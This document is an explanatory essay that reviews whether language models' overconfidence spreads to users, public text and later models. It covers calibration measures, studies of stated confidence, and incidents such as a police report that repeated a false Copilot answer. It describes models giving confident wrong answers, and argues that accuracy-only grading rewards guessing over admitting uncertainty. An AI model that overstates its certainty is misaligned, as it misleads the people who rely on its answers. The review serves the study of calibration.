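# Whether Language Models Pass Their Overconfidence to Users and to Later Models

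## Calibration, overconfidence and the four steps of the proposed loop

A language model is overconfident when it expresses more certainty in its answers than their accuracy warrants. Many people now use language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to look up facts and help them write. These users may adopt a model's confident tone and become too sure themselves. They may then publish text in the same tone, and developers may train the next model on that text. If all of this happens, overconfidence could pass from one generation of models to the next through their users.

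An episode from English policing shows the early part of such a chain. In October 2025, West Midlands Police wrote a report on an upcoming football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city on large public events. The officers wrote that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the report in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. One interviewee told his team that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable at first denied that the force had used AI for the report, but later admitted it in a letter that the technology site Gizmodo quoted.

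The officers' sentence contained no hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "reportedly" that makes a claim less certain. Someone looked up a fact, received a wrong answer and passed it on as true, and the report then leaked to the press. The false match appeared in writing only after the advisory group had advised against admitting Maccabi's supporters, though Cooke assumed that the commanders already had such errors in mind when they recommended keeping the supporters out. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and senior officers later quoted them in meetings and in evidence to Parliament.

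Journalists have published similar mistakes. In spring 2026 the New York Times attributed words to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that an AI tool had written while summarising his views. The editors wrote that the reporter should have checked the tool's output, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduced. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such cases in *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication Press Gazette.

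### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Overconfidence has to be judged over many answers. A source that gives 90% confidence to each answer should be wrong about one time in ten, so one confident mistake does not show that it is overconfident. Researchers therefore need a measure of confidence for each answer and a way to compare those measures with how often the answers are correct.

Stated confidence is the degree of certainty that a person or model expresses, as a number ("90% sure") or in words ("almost certainly"). For models, researchers call it verbalized confidence, to distinguish it from the probabilities a model computes internally as it produces each word. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds perceived confidence, which is how certain an answer sounds to its reader. Internal, stated and perceived confidence can differ for the same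 answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured stated confidence by asking models for a number between 0 and 1. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option, and their confidence was the probability they gave the option they favoured.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A source is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

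Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p

A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time on answers it gives with 70% confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model will still be wrong on the other 30%. Calibration provides a reliable warning of how often to expect mistakes.

Overconfidence is the simplest measure of a mismatch. For a set of questions Q,

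overconfidence(Q) = mean stated confidence − share of correct answers

The result is in percentage points, and a negative value means underconfidence. Michael and colleagues borrowed this measure from psychology, where researchers had long used it on people. Its weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model that is far too sure on some questions and far too cautious on others can score zero.

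Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids the cancellation. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy within each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × | accₘ − confₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference between accuracy and confidence, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the two measures should be reported together.

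The choice of bins also affects the result. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to people, with four bins for the 40 answers each person gave in a round. With only about ten answers per bin, even a perfectly calibrated person would show some error by chance. An ECE of 0.09 in one study may therefore not mean the same as 0.09 in another.

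Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, and it states 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 24 right. Its mean confidence is (60 × 90% + 40 × 60%) / 100 = 78%. Its accuracy is 69%, so it is overconfident by 9 points. In the 90% bin, accuracy is 45/60 = 75%, a gap of 0.15. In the 60% bin, accuracy is 24/40 = 60%, so there is no gap. ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The two measures agree only because no bin is underconfident. If the model had got 33 of the 40 answers in the 60% bin right, its overconfidence would have been zero, but its ECE would have doubled to 0.18.

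Neither number measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard warning that a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

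| 100 answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at 90% (45 right), 40 at 60% (24 right) | 78% | 69% | 9 points | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| The same answers, all at 69% | 69% | 69% | 0 points | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same answers, at 99% and 85% instead of 90% and 60% | 93.4% | 69% | 24.4 points | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 60 at 90% (45 right), 40 at 60% (33 right) | 78% | 78% | 0 points | 0.18 | 0.45 |

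Raising the stated figures from 90% and 60% to 99% and 85% nearly triples overconfidence but leaves discrimination unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. A model could therefore lead its users, or its successors, to sound surer about everything without making them worse at telling strong answers from weak ones. This would harm readers who act on the stated level of confidence, such as someone who checks only answers that a source is less than 80% sure of. That reader would check 40 of the 100 answers in the original example, but none after the rise.

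### What users are confident about

A user who consults a model can be confident about three different things:

- the model's answer, where confidence amounts to trust in the model on that question;
- the user's own unaided answer, which may come before the model's answer or on a later occasion without it;
- the answer that the user reaches with the model's help, whether by adopting the model's answer, overruling it or mixing the two.

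A user's unaided answers and the final answers she gives after consulting a model each have their own accuracy, and so their own calibration. Suppose a user is 60% confident and 60% accurate when she answers alone, and she consults a model that is right 80% of the time but always states 90% confidence. If she adopts its answers and its confidence, her final answers are more accurate than before, but she is overconfident about them by 10 points. Her confidence in her unaided answers may not have changed, in which case a researcher who asked only about those would report no effect. Alternatively, she might correctly discount the model's confidence to 80% but feel cleverer after the exchange, so that her confidence in her unaided answers rises to 70% while their accuracy stays at 60%. She would then be newly overconfident on questions she answers without a model.

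Whether a study can measure overconfidence usually depends on how it asks about confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to rate their confidence in planning an event and, separately, their confidence in an AI system's information for planning it, on a scale from 1 to 7 before and after the task. These ratings can show a rise in confidence but cannot by themselves show overconfidence, because no point on the scale corresponds to a share of correct answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li and colleagues asked for percentages instead. When the AI served as an adviser, people gave a prediction and their confidence in it, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and then gave a final decision and a second confidence rating. The paper also notes that earlier research had rarely examined confidence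 in the final, joint decision.

That gap matters for the proposed loop because an author who has consulted a model will mostly publish the answer reached with its help. Evidence about trust in the model, or about people's confidence when they work alone, is only indirectly relevant to that answer. Li and colleagues reason that if people's confidence changes while their accuracy does not, their calibration must change. But not every change in confidence is harmful, since an underconfident person who becomes more confident may end up better calibrated.

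People also sometimes state more or less confidence than they feel. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* gives the examples of a politician who doubts a policy but defends it with great confidence to win over voters, and an employee who is certain that his manager is wrong but says so tentatively to avoid friction. *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* argues that people use confidence reports strategically, to persuade others, and advises experimenters to word questions about confidence carefully. So a participant who reports 85% after seeing a model's 90% may have become surer, or may only have adopted the model's way of talking. The difference matters a lot for the participant's later decisions but hardly at all for people who read what the participant publishes, since they see only the stated confidence.

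### The four steps

The proposed loop consists of four steps:

1. The model overstates its confidence. Across many questions, the certainty it expresses exceeds the share it gets right.
2. Users take that confidence on. They become surer of answers they reached with the model, or of their own judgment, than their accuracy warrants.
3. Public text carries it. What users publish, often with a model's help in the writing, sounds more certain than the evidence behind it.
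4. The next model learns it. Developers train on that text, and the new model expresses more certainty than it would have done otherwise.

Parts of this loop already appear in the literature, though usually in work with a different concern. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models handle rare facts, describes how users over-rely on confident errors and how model output reaches the web and enters later training. Hu and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop in synthetic training data. In both works, the loop mainly destroys variety, as rare content drops out from one generation to the next, which researchers call model collapse. The claim that certainty also grows through such a loop is separate, because the next model could lose rare facts without sounding surer, or sound much surer without losing facts.

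Each step can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect. A model might hedge so heavily that it has no overconfidence to pass on. Users might adopt its confidence in full, discount it, or grow suspicious of a source that never sounds unsure. Their accuracy may also change. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a user whose confidence rises by 10 points and whose accuracy rises by 20 has become less overconfident. Writers can drop the model's "probably", or an editor can add one. A person who pastes a model's paragraph straight into an article skips the second step, because the text keeps the model's level of certainty whatever that person believes.

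The step in which text returns to training is just as uncertain. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) observes that developers who train on recent web text include some written by earlier models, whether they mean to or not. But that text is mixed with a great deal that people wrote unaided. Developers could also use post-training, the later stages in which examples, ratings and rewards shape how a model answers, to undo whatever certainty the model picked up from the web, or to add more.

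If one step reversed the effect, a rise in one model's overconfidence would make the next model more cautious, and if a step passed on nothing, the effect would stop along that route. If all four steps pass something on, the outcome depends on the loop gain, the fraction of a small rise in one model's overconfidence that returns in the next. The loop gain is hard to estimate because researchers measure the steps in different units. Studies of models and of their users can often report percentage points, whereas studies of text tend to count hedges or rate how certain a sentence sounds. Converting a missing "may" into percentage points also requires an assumption about how sure readers think a writer is with and without the word.

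## How confident language models sound and how often they are right

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can estimate the model's confidence from these probabilities, from the number it gives when asked how confident it is, or from the hedges in its prose. These estimates often differ, and many users see only the prose.

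### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce a particular string of text, which differs from how likely its answer is to be correct. Hu and colleagues point out that several strings can express the same answer. A model may split its probability between "7 March" and "March 7th", so each string gets a lower probability than the date itself. Written reasoning causes a different problem. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with accuracy, but their models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it tends to give C a high probability in its final answer, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

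Repeated sampling avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers ask the model the same question many times and count how many answers agree in meaning. If nine out of ten answers agree, researchers take the model's internal confidence to be 90%. This measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as fully confident.

When a language model states its confidence as a number, it generates that number as text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right. Like people, models tend to state round numbers. On one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61.1%. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities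 were multiples of 5%. The stated numbers were still informative. In the three models that allowed a comparison, they were about as well calibrated as the token probabilities and tended to be lower.

Hedges such as "probably" convey less detail than numbers because they have no fixed value, and a writer can leave them out. In one example of what can go wrong, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for an obscure birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three tries, all wrong.

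Suppose a user asks for a woman's birthday, and the model gives 7 March a probability of 6%, 15 June 5%, and every other date less. The software picks 7 March and discards the rest, which removes the uncertainty from the answer, and the user reads "She was born on 7 March." Repeated sampling would show an internal confidence of about 6%, but the sentence contains no hedge, and a reader would probably take it for a fact that someone had looked up. If the user then asks how sure the model is, it may well answer "95%", because people who state a date so flatly are usually sure of it.

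### Stated confidence and accuracy in recent models

In the original study of SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions, every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy (cited in Hu and colleagues). Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. The researchers built a test called LifeEval in which they could control difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability. On the hardest version, within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. On the easiest, within 20 years,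 they stated 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises because confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

Reasoning models' stated confidence matched their accuracy much more closely on this test. The five in the study had an average stated confidence of 53.5% and an accuracy of 54.2%, while the six chat models had an average stated confidence of 66.5% and an accuracy of 52.8%.

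Later models vary just as widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average of

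(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% can expect 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 0.367 because it was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and book wording.

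Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested more recent models on work like a junior financial analyst's. He created a folder of synthetic finance and insurance documents, wrote 41 questions about them, and ran each question three times. In one version the models could search only the files that held the answer, and in the other they had to search the whole folder. He also gave most of the models a short quiz on reading charts. The models gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer.

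| Test | Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart quiz | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | 1 |
| Chart quiz | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −8 |
| Chart quiz | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | 14 |
| Relevant files only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | 16 |
| Relevant files only | Claude Fable 5 | 91.8% | 89.4% | 2 |
| Whole folder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.7% | 78.9% | 19 |
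| Whole folder | Claude Fable 5 | 88.2% | 80.5% | 8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence whether it was right 97% or 79% of the time. Claude Fable 5 lowered its confidence a little on the hardest version, but by less than its accuracy fell. The accuracy figures for the document questions are somewhat too low because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed 46 of roughly 1,470 answers from wrong to right. Grading had a larger effect on another of Sánchez's results. In the whole-folder version, 72% of the six models' wrong answers initially had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

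### Whether hedges track internal confidence

A user who does not ask for a percentage has to judge a model's confidence from its wording. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed for the possibility that models use hedges differently from people but consistently. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when its internal confidence was near 80%, readers could learn what the word meant.

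The researchers had 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions from 11 datasets. They estimated each model's internal confidence in each sentence by repeated sampling, averaged it for each hedge, and checked how well these averages predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. On new questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 8 and 16 points, depending on the model. On other datasets, it was between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 8 and 12 points, but its internal confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used, so readers could learn little from its choice of hedge.

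Most models kept their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of this agreement came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For such models, a reader can learn more from whether the model hedges than from which hedge it uses. This may not hold in everyday use, because the researchers had told the models to mark their uncertainty, which most users don't do.

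### Models trust an answer more when it appears as their own

In a chat, hidden labels mark which messages came from the user and which the model wrote. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these labels to test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave it. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and placed a possible answer in either the model's message or the user's. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

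Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. Averaged over six models, the difference was 18 points when the model stated a percentage and 27 points when it chose a phrase from a seven-step scale between "very low" and "very high". It was 16 points when the researchers read the probability of the token "true". The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B.

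The researchers tested all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the models would not have chosen most of them. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label, but it does not show that models overstate their confidence by 18 or 27 points in answers they chose themselves. All six models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and most were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, when a user asks "Are you sure?", the model evaluates an answer labeled as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining.

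### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace confident errors to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. One-off details, such as a private person's birthday, follow no pattern from which the model could infer them, so it will make errors on them even if the text contains none. In the second, further training could teach the model to admit when it does not know. But developers judge their models mainly by accuracy, and a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining.

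Expected scores show why. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns 0. A guess is then worth p on average and abstaining is worth nothing, so guessing pays whenever p is above zero. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 point. A guess is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

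which is positive only if p is above 50%.

| Probability that the guess is right | Guess, right-or-wrong grading | Guess, 1 point off for errors | Abstain, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.06 | −0.88 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |

The 6% birthday guess is worth making under the first rule but is a bad mistake under the second. The confidence a model needs before answering also depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing improves the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds k / (1 + k), so a penalty of 3 requires 75% confidence and a penalty of 9 requires 90%.

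Most influential tests use the first rule. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten of them in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about widely cited tests of science, mathematics and programming.

This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains their tone less well. A grader who checks only the date gives "7 March" and "possibly 7 March" the same mark, so hedging neither raises nor lowers the model's score. Other pressures must favour the firm version, such as human raters who may prefer answers that sound sure, or graders who may mistake a heavily hedged answer for a refusal.

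Comparisons of models before and after post-training fit the explanation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised accuracy on MMLU by 3.7 points on average but raised expected calibration error by 0.13. The chat format added almost 0.03 more to the calibration error. Post-training includes many changes at once, so this result doesn't show that grading is the cause. Hu and colleagues cite more direct evidence that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's better outputs, harms calibration when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

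Some tests now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a company that compares AI models, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives abstentions zero. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers right, so it must have been wrong on about 12% of the questions and have abstained or answered only in part on the other 9%. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Two versions of Gemini 4 did so only 4% of the time, which shows that developers can train a leading model to abstain. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate does not show that a model knows much.

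### Training models to express their uncertainty

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to change the training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that gave models a separate reward for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

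Developers can also reward honest numbers. Suppose that a model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence c. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

and this is lowest when c = p. With p at 30%, stating 95% gives an expected score of 0.63, whereas stating 30% gives 0.21. A model that learns to minimise this score therefore has no reason to exaggerate.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, aimed at something slightly different, which they call faithful calibration. A model is faithful if the confidence it expresses matches its internal confidence, whether or not that internal confidence matches its accuracy. Their method has several steps:

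1. The model learns to attach a confidence score to every sentence it writes.
2. It answers each training question several times, and the researchers estimate its internal confidence in a sentence from how many of the other answers contradict it.
3. It earns a reward when the attached scores match these estimates, with further rewards for correct answers, for confidence that matches accuracy, and for the right format.
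4. It also predicts how well its scores will match. Among answers with above-average faithfulness, those with better predictions count for more in training.
5. A second model rewrites the text and replaces the scores with suitable hedges.

The fourth step is the "metacognitive feedback" in the title. Metacognition means judging one's own thinking. The researchers trained small models on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested them on ten datasets. They measured faithfulness from 0 to 1 (perfect). The figures for trained models are from before the rewriting step, which changed them little.

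| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B, with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a special prompt | 0.70 | 78% |
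| GPT-5, with a special prompt | 0.61 | 69% |

After post-training, the small models expressed their internal confidence more faithfully than two far larger models did, even though the larger ones had a prompt designed to help. The small models did not lose accuracy. This suggests that post-training can correct much of the mismatch between a model's internal confidence and its words.

Faithfulness does not guarantee that a model's confidence is justified. A faithful model that gives the same wrong answer every time will state it firmly. Metacognitive feedback made Llama 3.1 8B more faithful than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but the model's internal confidence predicted correctness less well, with a Brier score of 0.26 compared with 0.20. Both measures improved in Qwen3 8B.

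### Whether rising accuracy will close the gap

A sceptic could argue that overconfidence will soon stop mattering because models keep getting more accurate. A model whose stated confidence is 95% and whose accuracy is 93% is overconfident by only 2 percentage points. Even if its stated confidence were always 100%, it would be overconfident by only 7 points, because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers.

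On factual recall, the trend supports the sceptic. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later the best score was 67, on a version from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy. On the chart quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence (97.9%) nearly matched its accuracy (97.1%), which is almost exactly what the sceptic describes.

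But the same model was overconfident by 16 to 19 points on Sánchez's document questions. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a literature review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), concludes that small models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks and larger ones on difficult tasks. As models improve, people are likely to ask them harder questions, so the average question may not get easier for them. Accuracy also has a limit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, notes that some questions have no answer that any model could find, though a model can still abstain.

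The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. Of the 87 problems that were valid and still open, it solved nine, or 10.3%, with computer-checked proofs. Its average estimate had been 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The estimates still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70.

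This 51-point gap probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary users. The model chose the problems it expected to do well on, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated. Its estimates were also forecasts, and when it failed to find a proof, it did not claim to have one. A user who asked for a finished proof would have received partial progress on most of the problems, which is much less misleading than a confident false answer.

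Test results also overstate the everyday gap between confidence and accuracy, because researchers choose questions hard enough to separate one model from another. Suppose a model always states 98% confidence. A user asks it 90 routine questions, on which it is right 97% of the time, and 10 hard ones, on which it is right 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 95.3%, so it is overconfident by less than 3 points overall but by 18 points on the hard questions. Someone who writes about difficult or disputed matters can therefore pick up much more overconfidence from the model than someone who uses it mainly for routine facts, who can pick up only a little.

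## How overconfidence spreads between people

A user who consults an overconfident model may become overconfident too. Psychologists studied whether this happens with human advisors and partners long before chat assistants existed. Their experiments show when people adopt another person's confidence and when they turn against someone who sounded too sure.

### Measuring the influence of advice

Psychologists often measure the influence of advice with a judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a revised answer. When the answers are numbers, the researcher can calculate how far the judge moved:

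weight on advice = (revised answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight on advice measures how far a judge moves from her own answer toward an advisor's, from 0 if she ignores the advice to 1 if she adopts it completely. If she guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, the advisor says 300, and she changes her answer to 224, her weight on advice is 24/100, or 0.24. The average weight was also 0.24 in the first of three studies in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018). In the other two studies, judges discounted advice less when they were less confident in their own answers or trusted the advisor more.

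Researchers usually treat a weight below 0.5 as too low. If judge and advisor are equally accurate and make independent errors with variance σ², a revised answer that gives the advice a weight w has an error variance of

[(1 − w)² + w²] × σ²

The variance is lowest at w = 0.5, where averaging the two answers halves it. At w = 0.24 the variance is 0.64σ², so a judge who moves only about a quarter of the way toward the other answer still gets most of that reduction.

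The same design works for confidence. If a judge is 60% confident, sees an advisor's 90% and moves to 70%, she has covered a third of the distance. But a rise in confidence is often justified, because agreement between independent people is evidence that they are right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the judge is right 60% of the time, and an advisor who states 90% confidence has independently chosen the same answer. If the advisor really is right 90% of the time, the probability that their shared answer is correct is

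(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 93%

If the advisor is right only 70% of the time, the probability that an answer they agree on is correct is 78%. A judge who reasons perfectly but believes the advisor's stated confidence will therefore be overconfident by 15 points whenever the two agree.

### Why people trust advisors who sound sure

People often take confidence at face value. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, announced what appear to be the same experiments, in which the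 advisors assessed 24 stocks and two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

Price and Stone explain this preference by a confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. In their third experiment, the advisors' confidence even affected how many correct judgments the students thought each had made. Suppose two advisors are each right about 16 of 24 stocks, but one always states 67% confidence and the other 95%. The cautious advisor has the better Brier score, 0.22 against 0.30, yet someone who relies on the heuristic may still believe that the other advisor got more stocks right.

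The heuristic has a sound basis, because people are usually more likely to be right about the questions they are surer of. It misleads when people use it to compare two advisors. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, describe trait confidence, a stable tendency to state high or low confidence whatever the task. People with more cognitive ability tend to have more trait confidence, but the two are distinct. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), a judge who is about as accurate as an advisor should rescale the advisor's confidence to remove the effect of its average level, and consider only whether the advisor is more or less sure than usual.

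The heuristic is stronger in some situations than in others. In two experiments in *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (2026), participants had no information about how accurate other people were, and other people's confidence had the most influence on those who were unsure of their own estimates. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) argues that confidence should matter most when reasons are hard to put into words, since someone who can demonstrate the right answer may persuade others without sounding sure.

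It is less clear whether careful thinkers resist the heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a greater need for cognition, or enjoyment of hard thinking, preferred the overconfident advisor more strongly. Both results could be right, since people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily question their first impressions.

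### Whether people catch overconfidence from a peer

A client who hires the surer advisor trusts someone else too much, but she may be no surer of herself. Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, tested whether people also become surer of themselves after seeing a confident peer. In six studies, they asked participants to do a task and estimate their rank among others who did it, as a percentile from 1 to 99. They then calculated

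overplacement = estimated percentile − actual percentile

Overconfidence about one's rank in a group differs from the overconfidence that researchers measure in language models, because rank depends on how well other people did. In the first study, students rated strangers' personalities from photographs and got about 17 of 100 ratings right on average. A student could correctly place herself near the top of that group and still have gotten most of her ratings wrong.

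That study involved 104 students in 52 random pairs. They rated photographs alone and estimated their rank, worked with a partner on new photographs for 15 minutes, and then estimated again how well they had done alone. Partners' overplacement was not significantly correlated before they met (r = −0.12), but afterwards the correlation was 0.32. A student whose partner had started with 10 points more overplacement ended up about 1.5 points higher. Because the partners had also talked and shared an experience, the study could not isolate the effect of confidence.

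The other five studies were experiments in which participants guessed people's weights from photographs. Most saw the answers of an earlier participant whom the researchers had invented. The table gives the difference in participants' overplacement between the two conditions in each comparison. Cohen's d expresses that difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

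| Study | Participants | Comparison | Difference (percentile points) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 425, including 159 with no partner | Overplacing or calibrated partner | 26 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 255 | Real partner who had seen an overplacing or a calibrated person | 9 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 248 | Partner who claimed a high or a low rank | 13 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 404 | Overplacing or calibrated partner, tested at once | 21 | 0.72 |
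| 5 | 200 | The same, about three days later | 13 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 200 | The same, about three days later, on a word game | 9 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 125 | Overplacing or calibrated partner from the same university | 20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 123 | Overplacing or calibrated partner from a rival university | 3 | 0.12 |

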